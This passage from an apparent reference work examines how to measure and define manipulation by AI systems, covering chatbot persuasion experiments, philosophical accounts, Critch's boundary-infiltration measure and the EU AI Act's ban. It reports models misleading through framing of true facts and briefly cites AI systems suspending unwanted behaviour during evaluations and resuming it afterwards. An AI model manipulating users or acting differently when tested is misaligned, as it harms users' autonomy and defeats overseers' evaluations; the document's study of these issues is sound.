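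Mehta and colleagues also fitted a version of the model without the route from chatbot to user. It fitted the data much worse, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988. Dividing this by 2N ln 2, where N is the 180,921 messages that users sent, gives an estimated transfer entropy from chatbot to user of 0.012 bits per message. This is about 2% of the uncertainty in a label, which is H(0.153) = 0.617 bits. Over the 9,500 or so messages that an average participant sent, it adds up to roughly 113 bits. That total describes how much the chatbot's messages help to predict a very long series of labels. It could be just as large for a belief that appeared and disappeared many times as for one that changed permanently.

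The dependence may also not be causal. The researchers could not ethically run an experiment that encouraged delusions, and something outside the chat, such as a sleepless night, might have affected both sides of the conversation. Human raters also judged about a third of the user messages that the language model flagged to be false alarms, and errors like these can create apparent influence, as in the earlier survey of listeners' tastes. The language model also saw the three preceding messages when labelling each one, so a delusional reply from the chatbot might have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was. The participants came largely from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so the estimates may not apply to other users.

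*Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (Hu-Bolz and Stovold, 2025) calculates mutual information and transfer entropy between a user and a machine, but only in a simulation with no human participants. The simulation varies whether the user knows the task well, whether the machine runs on a strong or weak model, and whether the environment is complex or simple. The simulated user learns by trial and error which prompts to send. Equations with adjustable weights determine how strongly each part affects the others.

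When the weights were set so that the machine strongly influenced the user and changed slowly, the mutual information between them stayed high. In another setting, where the machine had almost no influence on the user, the mutual information peaked early and then fell, and the transfer entropy was mostly from user to machine. Hu-Bolz and Stovold call this second case parasitic because the machine gains information and the user gains very little.

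The simulation can show whether the measures detect an influence that the programmer has put in, but not how strongly real chatbots influence people, because the result depends on weights that the researchers chose and have not yet calibrated with real data. It also models the user's state as a level of knowledge, so it doesn't represent preferences.

### What remains unmeasured

Outside trials of tutoring, therapy and companion chatbots, most of these outcomes are beliefs or attitudes. The book and donation experiments come closest to measuring preferences, but each concerns one small decision. Neither tests whether months of use change what people want for its own sake, as in the earlier example of a recommender that leaves users less patient with anything long.

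Most of the measurements were also taken within minutes of a single conversation. The follow-up after five to ten months measured how much the effect of one or a few conversations fades, but many people use the same assistant every day. Hackenburg and colleagues leave repeated conversations, which might sustain the effects or add to them, as a question for future research.

The experiments are even less informative about channel capacity. For the five ways of promoting books, the capacity over whether someone picks a sponsored book is about 0.115 bits, reached by using the search engine and the openly persuasive chatbot about equally often. The other three methods don't increase the capacity, because their effects fall between those two. But a system free to write anything could have a much higher capacity than these five methods.

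In the 2025 political experiments, models given the basic instruction shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with no persuasion, and the instruction to use facts added another 2.3 points. Mutual information grows roughly with the square of the gap between two conditions, so a random choice between the two instructions would have only about 7% as much mutual information with people's later opinions as a random choice between persuading them and leaving them alone. A researcher who compared only the instructions could conclude that the system had little influence, even though it was changing opinions under both. The models also argued for only one assigned position on each issue. If a coin toss decided whether a model argued for or against that position, and the two effects were equal and opposite, the gap would be twice that between persuasion and silence, and the mutual information would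 be about four times as high.

A system might also change people's beliefs more by choosing each reply carefully or by using what it knows about the person. Hackenburg and colleagues tried both in 2025. In one test, the system generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one that another model predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open-source models, but only about 0.6 points to that of models from leading companies. Giving models personal information, such as the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, added 0.4 points on average. Personal information may have mattered less here than in the earlier political campaign example because a model can learn about people during a conversation, or because few arguments that persuade one person repel another.

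## What makes influence manipulation

The experiments described so far measured how much AI systems changed what people believed, bought or gave. Those measurements don't show whether the systems manipulated anyone. An honest adviser and a dishonest one can change people's beliefs by the same amount, so something other than the size of the effect must distinguish them.

### A teacher and a swindler

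Suppose a teacher runs a class on saving for retirement. Each pupil has to choose between two pension funds, X and Y, and has no opinion about them beforehand. X is cheaper for half the pupils and Y for the other half, depending on their age and salary. The teacher works out the cheaper fund for each pupil and recommends it. Afterwards, 80% of pupils believe the fund she recommended is cheaper for them, and 20% believe the other one is.

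A swindler runs the same class in another town. Whoever the pupil is, he recommends the fund that pays him more commission that day, which is X half the time and Y the other half. He uses the teacher's exact words, and 80% of his pupils believe him too.

The mutual information between the recommendation and the pupil's later belief is 1 − H(0.8) = 0.28 bits in both classes. If pupils in the two towns would also respond in the same way to any other message, or to none, then channel capacity, causal strength and divergence from a baseline are equal as well. So is the average effect in percentage points. The argument from this example has three premises:

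1. All of these measures depend only on how often the influencer sends each message and on how people's beliefs and preferences respond.
2. An honest influencer and a manipulator can match in both respects.
3. Only one of the two manipulates.

If all three are true, no measure of this kind can reliably distinguish manipulation from honest influence, however much anyone refines it.

Someone might doubt the second premise because pupils eventually see their fees. Half of the swindler's pupils would learn that they had paid too much, so a survey years later would find different beliefs in the two towns. But many people never compare their fees, and an auditor who has to wait for the victims to find out would detect the manipulation too late. Anyone who denies the third premise must hold either that the swindler does not manipulate his pupils or that the teacher does, and few people would accept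 either claim.

A better reply is that the auditor should record more. Let G be the fund that is actually cheaper for the pupil. The mutual information between the recommendation and G is 1 bit for the teacher and zero for the swindler, so recording G distinguishes them. (An adviser who always recommended the more expensive fund would also score 1 bit, so the auditor should also check how often the recommendations are right.) This reply is correct, so the argument shows only that manipulation can't be measured from messages, beliefs and preferences alone. It might still be measurable if the auditor records other variables.

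G doesn't separate every such pair, though. Suppose the commissions change, and the swindler now happens to earn more by recommending the cheaper fund to each pupil. He still follows the commission, but his recommendations are now as good as the teacher's. Anyone who thinks he is still manipulating his pupils has to point to another variable, such as what he would recommend if the commissions changed again. A full enough description of the two advisers, including their thoughts, would presumably reveal the difference. But we can't use information theory to decide which variables to add, so we need an account of what manipulation is.

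### Hidden influence and bypassed reason

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation in 2019 as hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes their explanation that the target isn't consciously aware of the influence and "couldn't easily become aware of" it. This definition fits the swindler, whose pupils don't know about his commission. It also fits misdirection, and gaslighting, which is making someone doubt their own judgement.

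The view that manipulation must be hidden fits less well with a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone. The parents know exactly what he is doing and why, yet people commonly call nagging manipulative, along with guilt trips and peer pressure. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reply that open pressure is never manipulation. It is coercion if the target can't resist it, and a target who could resist but gives in has merely acted on a bad reason. This reply is consistent, but it excludes some of the most familiar examples. Other philosophers have suggested that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but that doesn't cover nagging either, because the teenager's intention is obvious.

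To apply this account, an auditor would have to measure what people know about the influence on them. In Alan Strudler's version, influence is manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of how it works. An auditor could test for this by explaining the influence to a random half of the participants and checking whether the effect disappears. Salvi and colleagues did something similar in their bookshop experiment. A warning and "Sponsored" labels removed only about a sixth of the persuasive chatbot's effect, so most of the effect apparently didn't depend on shoppers' ignorance, unless they overlooked the warning.

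A second group of accounts defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. The clearest case would be a subliminal advert that made people buy a drink without thinking about it, if such adverts worked as well as people imagine. Taken literally, the definition excludes almost all other manipulation, including guilt trips, since someone who gives in to one has usually thought about it at length.

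A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is too broad. A smoker may learn nothing new from graphic pictures of diseased lungs, and an employer learns little from a good suit about what a job applicant is like on an ordinary day, but neither the pictures nor the suit seems manipulative. We could count some appeals to emotion as rational, but we would then need to say which ones, which is nearly the same as saying what makes influence manipulative.

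Moti Gorin objects that manipulators don't need to bypass or subvert reason, because they can offer good reasons. After the commissions change, the swindler gives each pupil a good reason to choose a fund, and the pupils weigh it properly. Gorin instead defines manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", which seems to include the swindler, since his advice depends on his commissions. One difficulty is deciding which reasons count, since a charity's appeal might track someone's moral reasons to give but ignore their financial reasons not to.

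Testing whether an influence bypasses reason would require data on how people reached their new beliefs. An auditor could randomly give people strong or weak arguments and see whether the strong ones persuade more. In the chatbot experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. This doesn't show that the chatbots bypassed anyone's reason, because a careful thinker can also believe a false statistic they have no way to check.

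### Faulty states, indifference and pressure

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if a person dwells on something that matters less to the choice than other things do. Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, does all of this to Othello, leaving him with false beliefs and unjustified jealousy. In *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, Werner (2024) considers Noggle's account the most significant recent effort to clarify the concept.

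The account is "influencer-centred" because the standards are the manipulator's own. On this view, a father who sincerely believes a conspiracy theory and teaches it to his son is not manipulating the boy, because he is trying to give him true beliefs. Other philosophers use objective standards, under which the father may be a manipulator without knowing it. The difference matters for AI systems because an auditor can often check whether a chatbot's claims are true, but it is much harder to tell whether the chatbot in any sense "believes" them.

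Nagging is a problem for this account too, since the parents who buy the phone needn't have any false belief or misplaced emotion. Noggle's encyclopedia entry lists such cases as a challenge for views like his. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum add a case in which manipulation improves someone's state of mind. A woman worries about her weight and agrees that she shouldn't drink that evening. Her friends secretly arrange for her to come across articles about the calories in alcohol, and she stays sober. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue that she would feel manipulated if she found out, even though her beliefs are true and her attention is on something relevant.

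*Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) quotes Michael Klenk's account, in which a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something and disregards whether the method reveals any reasons the person has for it. The manipulator doesn't have to be secretive or want the person to be wrong. This account seems to fit a recommender trained only to keep people watching well, because it recommends whatever holds their attention, whether or not they have a reason to watch. It also covers the teenager, because he would nag just as hard if his old phone worked perfectly.

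It may cover too much. A paramedic speaks slowly and softly to a patient panicking over a minor cut. She wants him to feel calm and doesn't care whether her tone reveals a reason to be calm, but hardly anyone would call that manipulation.

Klenk's condition is probably easier to test on an AI system than on a person. An auditor can't make a swindler repeat a decision under identical conditions, but can rerun a chatbot with the funds' fees swapped and see whether its recommendation changes. If the auditor varies the fees and the commissions separately, the mutual information between each of them and the recommendation shows which one the advice depends on. This distinguishes even the lucky swindler from the teacher. The method doesn't work if the system behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Franklin and colleagues cite cases in which AI systems suspended unwanted behaviour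 during an evaluation and resumed it afterwards.

Accounts based on pressure start from tactics such as nagging. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who isn't convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor would be upset if he refused. The doctor has neither forced nor persuaded him, and they count this kind of influence as manipulation. Measuring it would require knowing how much worse off the influencer makes people who refuse. Most philosophers who discuss pressure treat it as only one form of manipulation.

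The table shows which accounts would count four of these cases as manipulation.

| Case | Hidden influence | Faulty mental states | Indifference to reasons | Pressure | Ordinary usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iago deceives Othello | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Teenager nags for a phone | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Friends plant accurate articles | yes | no | no | no | disputed |
| Paramedic calms a patient | no | no | yes | no | no |

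One response is to combine several accounts and count influence as manipulation if it fits any of them. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) does this for AI systems that communicate in language. Its definition requires the person's response to benefit the system, and it lists pressure among the routes to manipulation. It doesn't require intent. It also includes some influence that is good for people, such as frightening pictures of what smoking does, on the grounds that developers would rather know about all such behaviour. That is sensible for a warning system, but it doesn't explain what the different forms of manipulation have in common. A minority of philosophers conclude that manipulation is too varied to define.

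### Four axes for AI systems

Carroll and colleagues reviewed this literature for AI systems and found that definitions vary along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

Researchers can look for incentives to influence people by drawing a causal influence diagram, which has an arrow for each causal link between the system's actions, the person's state and the reward. If a path leads from the action through the person's state to the reward, the system has an incentive to change that state. Designers can try to remove the incentive, or they can hide it, for instance by having the system plan with a false model in which its recommendations don't affect users. Either approach may make the system less useful.

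Intent separates systematic influence from accidents. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They don't claim such a system has a mind, and even a lookup table, which matches each situation to a stored response, could qualify. They discuss several tests, including one that co-author Henry Ashton adapted from criminal law. Under his test, a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it and benefits from it. Another approach is to change how the system's actions affect people. If the system then alters its behaviour in a way that preserves its influence, it was probably planning for that influence.

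An influence is covert to the extent that people are unaware of the specific ways the system is trying to change them. Asking them about it is unreliable because even designers don't fully understand how these systems work, and a question such as "Did the app change your mood?" can prompt people to say yes.

Harm is the most contentious of the four. An action harms someone if they would have been better off without it, so measuring harm requires a baseline. For a news feed, the baseline could be a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no feed at all. The choice is also political, because if users would have become more right-wing or more left-wing without the feed, someone has to decide whether preventing that harmed them.

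The first version of the paper, from March 2023, proposes that a system manipulates if it "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a human" and does so intentionally and covertly. The definition doesn't require harm, partly because of these difficulties, so hidden influence that benefits people still counts. It classes the swindler as manipulative but not the teacher, even if the school pays her by results, because her pupils know that she is trying to change their beliefs and how she does it. It also excludes open nagging.

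The words "as if" allow the definition to cover systems that no one has trained. A recommender with random settings has no reward, but if it happened to influence users covertly in many different situations, always in ways that kept them watching, it would count as manipulative. A lookup table that did this to one user in one situation and otherwise acted at random probably would not. If a system plans to influence people covertly based on a false model, and nobody is actually susceptible, the paper classes this as attempted manipulation. The mutual information between the system's actions and people's later states would be zero, so a measure of influence would not detect the attempt.

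Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that any behaviour is consistent with some incentive, since one can always invent a reward for that exact behaviour. They suggest considering only rewards that describe the system's behaviour compactly. Armstrong and Mindermann criticised a similar rule for inferring human preferences, because the simplest explanations may be absurd. An auditor of AI systems is in a better position, because the developer usually knows what reward the system received in training. A second problem is that a system might represent people in terms that have no human equivalent. It could then influence a part of someone's mental state that we have no name for, and its planning might not look like planning to influence anyone.

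### Does the concept make sense?

Steven Byrnes doubts that any definition of manipulation will work. In 2026 he argued that the everyday notion depends on an incoherent picture of free will.

According to Byrnes, people imagine a self whose decisions have no prior cause, and feel less free when they learn of one. A man who learns that a hormone from his empty stomach made him want lunch may feel slightly like a puppet. In this picture, a person acts freely when his action traces back to his own will, and has been manipulated when it traces back to someone else's. For example, if Bob lies to someone about what a button does and that person presses it, we blame Bob.

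But everyone's desires have causes, including biology, upbringing and circumstances. The better an observer can predict a person, the harder it is to find a point where the causes stop and free will starts. Byrnes expects a very capable AI system to see people as systems that respond predictably to whatever happens to them. The distinction between guiding and manipulating them might then not affect what it does. He adds that we tend to call influence "counsel" when we approve of it and "manipulation" when we don't.

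Byrnes considers several replacements and finds that none solves his problem. One is to call influence manipulative if it moves people away from the conclusions they would reach with unlimited time to reflect. But someone who reflected forever might go mad, and it isn't clear that most people would arrive at true beliefs. A system could instead learn which interactions people consider good, but over time it might change what people consider good. For now, he guesses that manipulation has no precise definition that would help make AI systems safe.

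One reply is to define deception without mentioning free will. One party deceives another by making false or selectively true statements that predictably give the other false beliefs, which the other then acts on in a way that serves the deceiver's preferences. This can happen even if every decision has a cause. The definition works for Bob and the button, but it helps less with Byrnes's main concern, influence on what people want, because a system can change someone's goals without giving them any false belief.

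Another reply is that counsel helps a person reason about what is good, whereas manipulation gets a result without that help. This distinction doesn't require uncaused choices either. A calculator's answer has causes, yet we can still ask whether the calculator works, and we can ask the same about someone's reasoning. A perfect predictor could also confirm whether a recommendation would change if the fees changed, since that is an ordinary causal fact. So Byrnes seems to be wrong if he means that full knowledge of causes would erase every distinction between the teacher and the swindler. His view is more plausible for final preferences. A pension fund's fees are documented, but if two people reason carefully and end up with different final preferences, there may be no fact about which of them reasoned well.

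How much this vagueness matters depends on what the definition is for. Some who replied to Byrnes accept that the line is blurred and would leave hard cases to human judgement. That could be enough for an auditor sorting transcripts, since people often classify things with vague concepts. But Byrnes wants a concept that would still constrain a system much more capable than its designers. A definition that works for the auditor might not do that, because such a system might look for influence that technically doesn't count as manipulation.

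### The European Union's ban

Lawmakers have had to choose a definition anyway. Franklin and colleagues examine the ban on manipulative AI in the version of the EU's AI Act that the European Parliament adopted as its negotiating position in June 2023. The wording of the final law is a separate matter. In Parliament's version, the ban applies to an AI system when all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
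- The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- This causes someone to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

The text exempts approved therapy with specific informed consent. A separate clause bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, such as their age or economic situation, to distort their behaviour in ways that cause significant harm.

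Only the third condition is about the size of an influence, and it requires a comparison with a baseline. A court might use a randomised experiment to show that a chatbot caused more people to buy something, but not which buyers would have bought it anyway. The harm condition makes the ban much narrower than most of the philosophical definitions. The ban would not cover the swindler whose commissions happen to favour the cheaper fund, because his pupils lose nothing.

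Parliament's text doesn't define what makes a technique manipulative. Franklin and colleagues follow Carroll and colleagues in recommending incentives, intent and covertness as criteria. They accept that covertness is only a proxy, because people can recognise a guilt trip and still give in to it. They would also broaden "subliminal" to include cases where people perceive the message but are unaware of the attempt to influence them, of how it works, or of its effect on their decisions, values or beliefs. They define an informed decision as one that requires comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI system's influence, and the absence of manipulation. The last requirement makes the definition circular, because the ban identifies illegal manipulation partly by whether it impairs informed decisions.

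Their main criticism is that the text protects behaviour but not preferences, although they argue that each affects the other. A recommender learns what people like from what they do and changes what it shows them. This changes their behaviour, and with it their preferences, which the recommender then learns again. The critics therefore want the law to ban systems that purposefully and materially distort preferences, including unconscious likes and dislikes.

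The proposal would close a gap, but it would be hard to enforce. A regulator can prove a purchase from its record, but to prove a changed preference, it would first have to decide what to record as the preference. Parliament's wording also requires a decision that someone would not otherwise have taken and that causes significant harm. In the case of the video app that gradually makes its users impatient with long films, there may be no such decision, because the change happens over thousands of evenings of picking short clips.

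## The route by which influence reaches a person

A drug, unlike a speech, can change someone without passing through anything they perceive. Some accounts of manipulation, such as those based on hidden influence, are partly about this kind of difference. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a formal definition that depends on the path an influence takes into a person and gives a result in bits.

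### Inside, outside and boundary

Critch divides the whole world into four parts at each time t. V is the person's interior (he calls it the viscera), including their thoughts. P is the passive boundary, which the outside world mainly controls, such as the signals reaching the eyes and ears. The active boundary is what the person mainly controls, such as speech and movement. Critch labels it A, but A already stands for the system's action here, so M will stand for the person's own movements and words. E is the environment, meaning everything else, including any AI system. He then defines infiltration as

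aggregate over t of I(Vₜ₊₁, Mₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Mₜ, Pₜ)

Suppose an observer knows everything about a person's interior, behaviour and perceptions at time t. The conditional mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing the rest of the world would improve their prediction of the person's next interior state and behaviour. The aggregate over time can be an average or a maximum. A maximum would reveal a single severe intrusion that an average over many years would hide.

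Critch defines exfiltration as the reverse of infiltration, with information getting from the interior to the environment without passing through behaviour. Mind-reading would be an example. If infiltration and exfiltration are both zero, the boundary is a Markov blanket, so the interior and the environment affect each other only through it. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plain-language account of Critch's idea, defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket.

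Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone slips a tasteless sedative into a woman's drink, and she falls asleep only if the sedative is there. When she swallows, nothing she thinks, does or tastes reveals the drug. Only the environment predicts whether she will fall asleep, so infiltration at that step is 1 bit.

Now suppose a coin toss decides whether a colleague falsely tells her that her train is cancelled, and she believes him. Once we know the sounds reaching her ears, knowing about the colleague or the coin doesn't help predict her belief. So infiltration is zero, even though the mutual information between the colleague's action and her belief is 1 bit.

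Infiltration would also be zero if the colleague were telling the truth, so it distinguishes drugs from speech but not lies from honest reports. The teacher and the swindler who recommended pension funds both score zero. This is a serious limitation for auditing chatbots, because they reach their users through a screen or a speaker. One commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* argues that knowing an attacker can get in only through the senses doesn't help much, because people don't understand their own minds well enough to rule out weaknesses. The commenter suggests that the only responsible way to deal with a superintelligent environment might be to take in nothing from it for a very long time.

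The result for the drug depends on what counts as perception. Critch's variables describe the world in full physical detail. If P includes every molecule that touches the woman's tongue, the drug passes through P just as the lie does, and infiltration is zero. The drug counts as infiltration only if we limit P to what her senses register.

The length of a time step also affects what counts as infiltration. If each step lasts an hour and the colleague has already decided to lie when the hour begins, the lie can change her belief without appearing in the perceptions recorded at its start. The lie then counts as 1 bit of infiltration.

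It can also be unclear where a person ends. In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) proposed a related measure for finding biological individuals in data without assuming their boundaries. If the system is a person, the measure is I(Sₜ₊₁;Eₜ | Sₜ), where S is the person's whole state and E is the state of the environment. This is a one-step transfer entropy from the environment to the person, so it also counts influence through the senses. To find a boundary, Krakauer and colleagues add parts of the environment to the system and check whether the larger system's future is easier to predict from its own state and depends less on what remains outside.

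If someone relies on an AI assistant to remember appointments and plans, this procedure might count the assistant's memory as part of the person. Secretly editing that memory would then infiltrate the person. If the memory counts as part of the environment instead, the same edit only gives the person a false entry to read.

### Crossings that a person permits

Critch doesn't consider every crossing a violation. He describes a living system by a decision rule that gives probabilities for the next V and M based on the current V, M and P. In his example, two single-celled organisms open their membranes to exchange DNA. The exchange crosses both boundaries, but neither organism has violated the other because each opened its membrane by following its own rule.

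Permission can also have limits. Critch imagines a customer who lets an electrician in to repair a thermostat. She has not agreed to let him use it to send emails from her account, even though he would be working only on something electrical.

An auditor can't tell from the amount of infiltration whether the person gave permission. If the woman had volunteered for a trial in which a coin toss decided whether she got a sedative or a placebo, infiltration would again be 1 bit. The auditor has to find out separately how she came to swallow the drug.

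A decision rule also describes only what someone does, and Critch says explicitly that it doesn't measure how well they decide. A man whose rule is to open his door to anyone in uniform will let in a burglar who wears one. Taken literally, Critch's exemption would mean the burglar violated nothing by coming in.

Critch is also concerned about influence that his formula gives a value of zero. A conversation that changes what someone wants, for example, produces no infiltration because it reaches them through their senses. Yet he calls letting someone else change your preferences a profound kind of vulnerability, and treats it as opening a boundary. Bayes' theorem gives a rule for how beliefs should change in response to evidence, but he knows of no similar rule for preferences.

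### Which histories to count

Like the other conditional measures, infiltration can miss a causal influence. Krakauer and colleagues concede this about their own measure, which is zero whenever the system's state predicts the environment's effect. If a nurse sedates a patient whenever he is agitated, and never otherwise, the agitation predicts the sedative and infiltration is zero.

A sedative with an unmistakable bitter taste also gives zero, because the taste reveals the drug, even though the taste doesn't put the woman to sleep. An experiment could detect the influence in both cases by changing the drug while keeping the agitation or the taste the same.

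A critic of Critch's definition raises the related problem that infiltration depends on a probability distribution over possible histories of the world, and it isn't clear which distribution to use. The critic's example is Lenia, a simulated world of moving patterns. If we only consider histories in which one pattern glides through empty space, many arbitrary ways of dividing that world would probably have low infiltration, because nothing ever tests the boundary. Including histories in which the pattern dodges bullets would help rule these out, but someone has to decide which threats to include and how common they are. The critic would instead start from a causal model of that world's mechanisms and find boundaries by intervening on it.

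The choice also matters for people. If someone drugs one drink in a thousand, the average infiltration is 0.011 bits per drink. If they drug half the drinks, it is 1 bit, even though the drug has the same effect on anyone who swallows it.

Yang, Pan and Zhang (2025), in *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition*, make the same objection to Krakauer and colleagues' measures. Their alternative computes mutual information after an intervention that makes every state of the system and the environment equally likely. They tested it on cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. They ran ten-cell automata for 200 steps from different starting patterns and calculated the mutual information between a cell's successive states. Under some rules this mutual information depended heavily on the starting pattern,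 whereas their own measure doesn't depend on it.

For the drugged drinks, the intervention gives 1 bit no matter how rarely anyone uses the drug, so it measures what the drug could do rather than how often it is used. The result also depends on how the auditor lists the possible states. If the list contains three equally effective sedatives and one "no drug" state, three quarters of the hypothetical drinks contain a sedative, and the value falls to 0.81 bits.

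### Truth and interest

A test for speech has to consider what determines the message as well as how it reaches the person. The test below is an illustration made for this reference, not an established method.

Let W be whether a claim is true, and let G be what the speaker wants the listener to believe about it. W and G are modeled as independent fair coins. (In the pension example, G stood for the cheaper fund, which corresponds to W here.) Let B be what the listener believes afterwards. I(W;B) measures how closely the belief follows the truth, and I(G;B) measures how closely it follows what the speaker wants.

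An honest adviser always reports W, and a self-serving one always asserts G. If the listener believes whatever they hear, the action carries 1 bit about the belief in both cases. But the honest adviser scores 1 for truth and 0 for interest, while the self-serving one scores 0 for truth and 1 for interest.

Suppose a speaker tells the truth only when it suits him and otherwise says nothing. His listener trusts him and stays undecided when he is silent. She believes the claim a quarter of the time, disbelieves it a quarter of the time and is undecided the other half, so her belief has an entropy of 1.5 bits. If we know W, she either believes the truth or is undecided, with equal probability, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so I(W;B) is 0.5 bits. The same calculation gives 0.5 bits for I(G;B), even though every statement he makes is true.

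| Speaker | I(A;B) | I(W;B) | I(G;B) | Listener is right | Listener is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the truth | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Asserts whatever suits him | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Guesses at random | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Always asserts the opposite of the truth | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Tells the truth only when it suits him | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| Same speaker, but the listener knows his interest | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

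The fourth speaker gets the same scores as the honest adviser, so an auditor also needs the last two columns.

In the last row, the listener knows what the speaker wants her to believe, so she correctly infers from his silence that the truth is the opposite. He then scores as if he were honest, although his behaviour hasn't changed. Listeners may often lack this knowledge. In the bookshop experiment, Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any bias or steering. Only 22.3% of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot said yes, as did 14.6% of those whose chatbot was told to hide its persuasion.

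### Misleading people with true statements

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model argued for conspiracy theories while restricted to true claims. It still raised belief by 4.55 points (95% interval 2.51 to 6.58), about a third of the effect in earlier experiments without the restriction. Arguing against the theories reduced belief by 10.98 points. The restriction helped, but a model could still emphasise suggestive facts, leave out context, or combine true claims to imply a false conclusion.

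Omission is only one way to do this, and it may not be the most common. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (*JANUS*, 2026) gave language models 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against. Each model summarised the facts twice, once with neutral instructions and once on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as a university that wants more students. The facts and their order were the same both times, so only the instructions differed.

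Across 12 model configurations, the goal hardly changed which facts the summaries included, but it raised the chance that a favourable fact came before an unfavourable one by 4 to 17 percentage points. The wording also became more favourable to the institution in every configuration, for instance by describing a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900". Giannouris and colleagues measured changes in the text, not in readers' beliefs, so their results don't give a value for I(G;B), but they suggest that an auditor who checks only for false or missing facts would overlook most of the distortion.

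Punishing false statements can also make listeners' beliefs less precise. *Truth and Deception* (2026) presents an economic model in which language is too limited to describe the world exactly. In the model, a lie is a message that differs from the one the language prescribes, whereas deception means causing an incorrect belief. A higher penalty for lying reduces the bias in what the speaker reports, but it also lets more of the language's imprecision into the listener's belief. A listener can sometimes learn more from an inexact statement than from a literally correct one, which is a reason to test beliefs as well as statements.

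### Where the test fails

The test can't detect self-interest that always coincides with the truth, as when the swindler's commissions happen to favour the cheaper fund. If W and G are always equal, the honest and self-serving advisers both score 1 for truth and 1 for interest.

If W and G agree 90% of the time, I(G;B) is still 0.53 bits for the honest adviser, although she ignores her interest. Conditioning on the truth corrects this, since I(G;B | W) is zero for her and 0.47 bits for the self-serving adviser. The conditional measure is also higher than I(G;B) for the speaker in the earlier example who tells the truth only when it suits him, at a full bit. But when truth and interest always agree, it is zero for everyone, so the auditor has to vary the two separately, as with the fees and commissions.

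Matters of taste have no W, because there is no fact about which novel a reader ought to enjoy, but the interest half of the test still applies. In the bookshop experiment, sponsorship was independent of the books' merits, so the earlier figure of 0.58 bits measures how far a shopper's choice followed the shop's interest. An auditor could replace W with how well a book suits the reader. Participants who used a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than those who used the search engine, but were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it.

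Even on factual matters, a system can influence choices without changing beliefs about the facts. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) points out that an accurate and balanced answer can still steer someone towards an action that benefits an advertiser. One example is the sponsored follow-up questions that the AI search company Perplexity offered and has reportedly phased out. The answers might all be true, but an advertiser would have influenced what the user thought about next. The paper adds that a system could gradually shape what people value by repeatedly favouring certain brands, though it notes that direct evidence of this in commercial systems is limited.

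Questions of value are even harder. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to give up a well-paid job to care for his father. An auditor could define W as the option that best fits the values the man held before the conversation, but the conversation may give him good reasons to reconsider them.

The interest half can fail here too. If a developer builds a chatbot to convert everyone to one religion, G never varies, so I(G;B) is zero, as it was for the assistant with a single message. Comparing the converts with a baseline would reveal the influence, but the auditor would still have no W for judging their new values.

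## Teaching and explanation

Good teachers intentionally change what people believe. Suppose a school has room in its geology class for only half its pupils and tosses a coin to decide who gets in. At the end of term, 95% of those who took the class believe that moving plates cause earthquakes, compared with 5% of the others. The mutual information between the coin toss and the belief is 1 − H(0.05) = 0.71 bits, more than 20 times the value for the two articles, yet hardly anyone would call the geology teacher a manipulator.

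Philosophers of education have mostly contrasted teaching with indoctrination, which overlaps with manipulation but need not be hidden. Pupils at a strict religious school, for example, may know exactly which beliefs the school is trying to instill and how.

### Content, method, intention and outcome

One way to define indoctrination is by what the teacher teaches. *Indoctrination* (Ranalli, 2022) describes the ideology theory, on which a teacher indoctrinates students by getting them to accept an ideology, such as Marxism, Christianity or liberal democracy. The theory seems to count it as indoctrination when an ordinary civics class teaches students why democracy is just. It could make an exception for true or well-supported ideologies, but reasonable people disagree about which ones those are.

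A similar disagreement arises over what teachers may present as fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Education* (2025) describes two rival standards for when a topic counts as controversial. Under the first, a topic is controversial whenever politicians disagree about it, so teachers should present the causes of climate change as an open question. Under the second, it is controversial only when the relevant experts have not settled it, so teachers can present those causes as fact.

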